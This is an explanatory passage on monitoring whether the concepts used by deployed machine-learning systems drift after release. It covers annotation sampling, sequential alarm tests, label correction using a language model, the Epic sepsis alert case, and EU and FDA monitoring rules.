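The deployer first needs a written definition of each concept. For "pedestrian", it might include people in wheelchairs, people pushing bicycles and children half hidden by a parked car, and exclude cyclists, passengers, cardboard figures and pictures on buses. It also has to cover hard cases, such as the scooter rider on the pavement. Otherwise annotators will decide these cases for themselves, and a later change in the remapping table may come from the annotators rather than the detector.

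Developers then collect near misses, which are examples just inside or just outside the definition, and record how the detector responds to each kind. In the earlier example, the detector fired on 90% of cyclists, but cyclists appeared in only 1% of pedestrian-free moments. Developers would have to sample about 1,000 of those moments at random to find ten cyclists, but they could expose the fault immediately by choosing ten pictures of cyclists to test.

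Some near misses happen in conditions the developers didn't design for. Hodge and colleagues contrast a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, with a European sign so rare that the model never learned it. The first calls for a limit on where the car may drive, and the second for more training data.

The deployer should also keep a copy of the released model, the near-miss set, and the original table with the places and dates it covers, and it needs to name the person who can switch the system off. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US healthcare safety non-profit, similarly urged buyers of medical AI to settle how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

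### Two random samples

Once the policy is running, annotators regularly check a random sample of moments when the detector fired to see how many firings were correct. They also check a random sample of moments when it did not fire to see how many pedestrians it missed.

To estimate a share p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, annotators need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

moments. If about 84% of firings are correct, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.84 × 0.16 / 0.05² ≈ 207 annotated firings. A margin of 2 points takes about 1,290.

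Misses are harder to find because they are spread over all the moments when the detector is silent. Suppose the detector is silent 88.7% of the time and misses a pedestrian in 2% of all moments. Then 2/88.7, or about 2.3%, of silent moments contain a missed pedestrian, and finding ten takes about 440 annotations.

These figures match the darker streets in the earlier example, where the firing rate stayed at 11.3% while the detector got much worse. Suppose 55 of 207 annotated firings are correct and ten of 443 silent moments contain a pedestrian. The annotators can rebuild the table in three steps:

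- Pedestrian present and detected: 11.3% × 55/207 = 3.0% of all moments.
- Pedestrian present and missed: 88.7% × 10/443 = 2.0% of all moments.
- Hit rate: 3.0 / (3.0 + 2.0) = 60%, down from 95% at release.

The remaining 8.3% of moments are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is 8.3/95, or about 8.7%. The hit rate is based on only ten misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 76%, but even 76% is far below 95%. At 30 seconds each, the 650 annotations take about five and a half hours. Twenty concepts would take about 110 hours, or less if annotators check the same silent moment for several concepts.

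Annotators should not see the detector's output, which could sway them. The sampled moments should be far apart, because thirty consecutive frames of one pedestrian provide little more information than a single frame. A second person should check every recorded miss. At release, only about 0.6% of silent moments contained a pedestrian, so an annotator who mistakenly reported a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes would record more false misses than real ones.

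### When annotators find no errors

If annotators check n moments and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is the rule of three. With an error rate of p, the chance of n correct moments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If 300 silent moments contain no missed pedestrian, up to 1% of all silent moments could therefore still contain one. The minimum hit rate this implies depends on how common pedestrians are. On the busy road, where the detector correctly finds a pedestrian in 9.5% of moments, the minimum is about 91%. On the quiet road, where it finds one in 0.95% of moments, the same result implies a minimum of only about 49%.

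For rarer concepts, random sampling becomes impractical. Suppose pedestrians appear in one moment in 1,000, and the detector misses 40% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. To find ten misses, an annotator would have to label about 24,500 moments when the detector did not fire.

Targeted sampling focuses on moments where misses are most likely, such as those with scores just below the threshold. A million moments on this road include 400 missed pedestrians. If 300 of them are among 20,000 moments with scores near the threshold, the deployer can expect to find ten misses by annotating only about 670 of those moments. To estimate the overall miss rate, the deployer multiplies the miss rate in each group by that group's share of all moments and adds the results.

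The other 100 misses, where the detector confidently reported no person, are still almost impossible to find by random sampling. To find them, a deployer needs an independent source, such as a laser scanner that detects a person-sized object, a driver's report, or one of the scene checkers described earlier, though each of these will also miss some kinds of cases.

### Alarms over many concepts and weeks

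The Bonferroni correction described earlier can hold the chance of a false alarm to 5% a week across all of a deployer's concepts, but over a year of independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 93%. A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the deployer tests.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe such a test, which builds on earlier work by Podkopaev and Ramdas. Here is how it could work for the share of "pedestrian" firings that are wrong:

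1. Set the false-alarm budget. For 20 concepts with two samples each, a total budget of 10% allows each sample 0.25%. Reserve 0.05% for uncertainty about the baseline and 0.2% for later weeks.
2. Put an upper limit on the baseline. If 16% of 500 firings were wrong before release, add a margin of √(ln(1/0.0005) / (2 × 500)), or 8.7 points. The limit is 24.7%.
3. Add the largest increase the deployer will tolerate, say 5 points. The alarm line is then 29.7%.
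4. Annotate 20 firings a week, average the errors over all weeks so far, and subtract a margin to get a lower limit on the true average.
5. Raise the alarm when this lower limit crosses the alarm line.

The weekly margin has to hold in every week at once. Zhang and colleagues use a formula that adapts to how much the errors vary. A simpler margin for week t, which also works, is

√(ln(t(t + 1) / 0.002) / (40t))

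It allocates 1/(t(t + 1)) of the 0.2% budget to week t. These fractions (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) never add up to more than 1.

On the darker streets, about 73% of firings are wrong. If the car had worked there from the start, the lower limit would typically be 31% after one week and 41% after two, so the alarm would sound almost immediately. If it moved there after ten normal weeks, detection would take about nine weeks, and after a normal year about 30 weeks, because the earlier good results lower the average error rate.

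The deployer can shorten the wait by restarting the average every 13 weeks and giving each restart a quarter of the 0.2% budget. The longest typical wait then falls to about eight weeks, but the 10% limit on false alarms applies to each year rather than to the system's whole life.

The test works less well on moments when the detector reports no pedestrian. Missed pedestrians would rise from 0.6% to 2.3% of those moments, an increase of only 1.7 points, and shrinking the simple margin to that size would take more than 20,000 annotations. Sampling moments when a laser scanner or street sensor detects a person works better. If the detector does as well on those people as on others, its miss rate among them would rise from 5% to 40%, which the test can detect quickly.

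### Letting a model write most of the annotations

A language model can annotate far more moments than people can afford to, but it makes mistakes of its own. Zhang and colleagues correct for them with a small human sample:

estimated error rate = A + (H − B)

A is the error rate the model finds in a large sample. H and B are the error rates that people and the model, respectively, find in a second, smaller sample. Suppose the model marks 20% of 1,000 firings as wrong. On another 100 firings, people mark 26% as wrong and the model marks 18%. The model's rate is 8 points too low on the smaller sample, so adding 8 points to the original 20% gives a corrected estimate of 28%.

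As long as both samples are random and come from the same period, the estimate is right on average even if the model annotates poorly, though it will be less precise. If the model and the human annotators disagreed on ten of the 100 firings, the corrected estimate would be about as precise as one from 175 human annotations.

In practice, the savings have been modest. Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one human label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step.

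| Test | True average error passes the limit | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with model labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

On the language-model test, the alarm came earlier with a better annotator, at step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 wrote the labels and step 509 when a small Qwen model did. Both figures come from a monitor that gives the annotator's labels less weight when they have recently been less informative. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a deployer who wanted a lower chance would wait longer for the alarm.

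Monitors that need no human labels are cheaper, but they rest on assumptions that are hard to check. The label-free monitor in the photograph test never raised an alarm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models instead, and proves that this detects deterioration under certain assumptions about how the data change.

The human sample cannot correct errors it doesn't contain. If the model overlooks the same rare pedestrians as the detector, and none of them appear among the 100 moments that people check, the correction will be zero. Both the people and the model need the current definition. If both use the definition from before the new scooter rule, their labels will agree and the change will go undetected.

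### Choosing a response

Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy that developers write before deployment, covering what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess the impact, and how to fix the cause. The immediate step is usually to switch to a fallback mode that does not depend on the suspect concept. The car might avoid unlit streets or hand over to a human driver, and a hospital might return to its earlier clinical rules.

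The annotations then help the deployer choose a lasting repair.

| What the annotations show | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores have moved, but pedestrians still score well above everything else | Set a new threshold using the new annotations |
| Scores with and without pedestrians now overlap much more | Train a new detector with annotations from the new place |
| Most errors involve one kind of object, such as cyclists | Train a new detector with more examples of it, and avoid places where it is common until then |
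| The concept is right, but the actions are wrong | Repair the policy, since a better detector will not help |
| No fallback is safe enough, or nobody can obtain true values | Withdraw the system |

A new threshold would not be enough on the darker streets, where the hit rate was 60% and the false-alarm rate was 8.7%. If scores with and without pedestrians both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of pedestrians again would also trigger false alarms in about 51% of pedestrian-free moments. The car would brake far too often, so the deployer needs a new detector, and a fallback until that detector is ready.

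After any repair, the deployer has to measure a new baseline, rerun the near-miss set and restart the sequential test, because the old limits apply only to the detector before the repair.

### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

One well-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. Nurses had complained of too many alerts.

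The researchers then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems.

| | Three weeks before first Covid-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%. The other 410 alerts must have come from new patients or from changes in the condition of existing ones.

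The count does not show whether "sepsis" had changed meaning, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Covid-19 patients were often severely ill, and many of the alerts may have been correct. The researchers add that even correct alerts might have been unsuitable, since hospitals had built many of their responses around bacterial sepsis. A written definition that explicitly included or excluded severe viral infection would have made the question easier to answer. Reviewing about 200 alerts from before the pandemic and 200 from during it could have shown whether precision had fallen.

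Michigan's nurses noticed the change because alerts rose quickly and created work for them. A fall in alerts would have been easier to miss, as are slow changes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008–2010. A model retrained on data up to 2016 missed about as many cases whether or not it was then adapted with 1,500 unlabelled recent records.

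The performance of version 2 of the Epic model still varies from place to place. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, with many false alarms. The paper recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Hospitals often adopt such tools without doing so.

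### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to monitor high-risk systems in use. The guide *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains that providers must systematically track performance, collect data on real-world operation and use that data to manage risk.

Much of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Under the regulation, the European Commission will no longer issue a binding template for monitoring plans, but must publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

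It is less clear whether the monitoring duty already applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats it as in force since 2 August 2026 for some regulated products. But the rules that determine which products count as high-risk do not apply until 2028, so the duty probably can't be enforced before then. The standards are also unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one had appeared, on quality management.

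High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Retraining a detector might count as such a change, but a new environment presumably would not, even if it made the same detector fire on the wrong things.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still gathering evidence. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of medical AI in use, what prompts a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. The FDA stated that it was not proposing any policy. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper that also asks about monitoring generative AI devices after release. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI,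 surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include finishing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

The FDA, which has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, is also paying for monitoring. ECRI (2026) announced in December that it had won a contract to track how AI devices perform in real use. It will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so results will not be available soon. In September, the agency also funded a project in which several language models will evaluate AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The problem of model-written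 annotations will arise in this project on a large scale.

None of these rules or projects specifically addresses whether a system's intermediate concepts still match their names. The EU's duty concerns the performance of the whole system, and the FDA's questions concern a device's inputs, outputs and results. A concept falls within their scope if it is an output, as "sepsis" is, or if its failure harms the final result. A provider could therefore monitor as required and never check the "pedestrian" detector in the earlier ambulance example, where the action was right every time until the rule changed.

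In the safety cases that Hodge and colleagues describe, each learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, has its own safety requirements, and developers have to keep the evidence that it meets them up to date for as long as the system operates.
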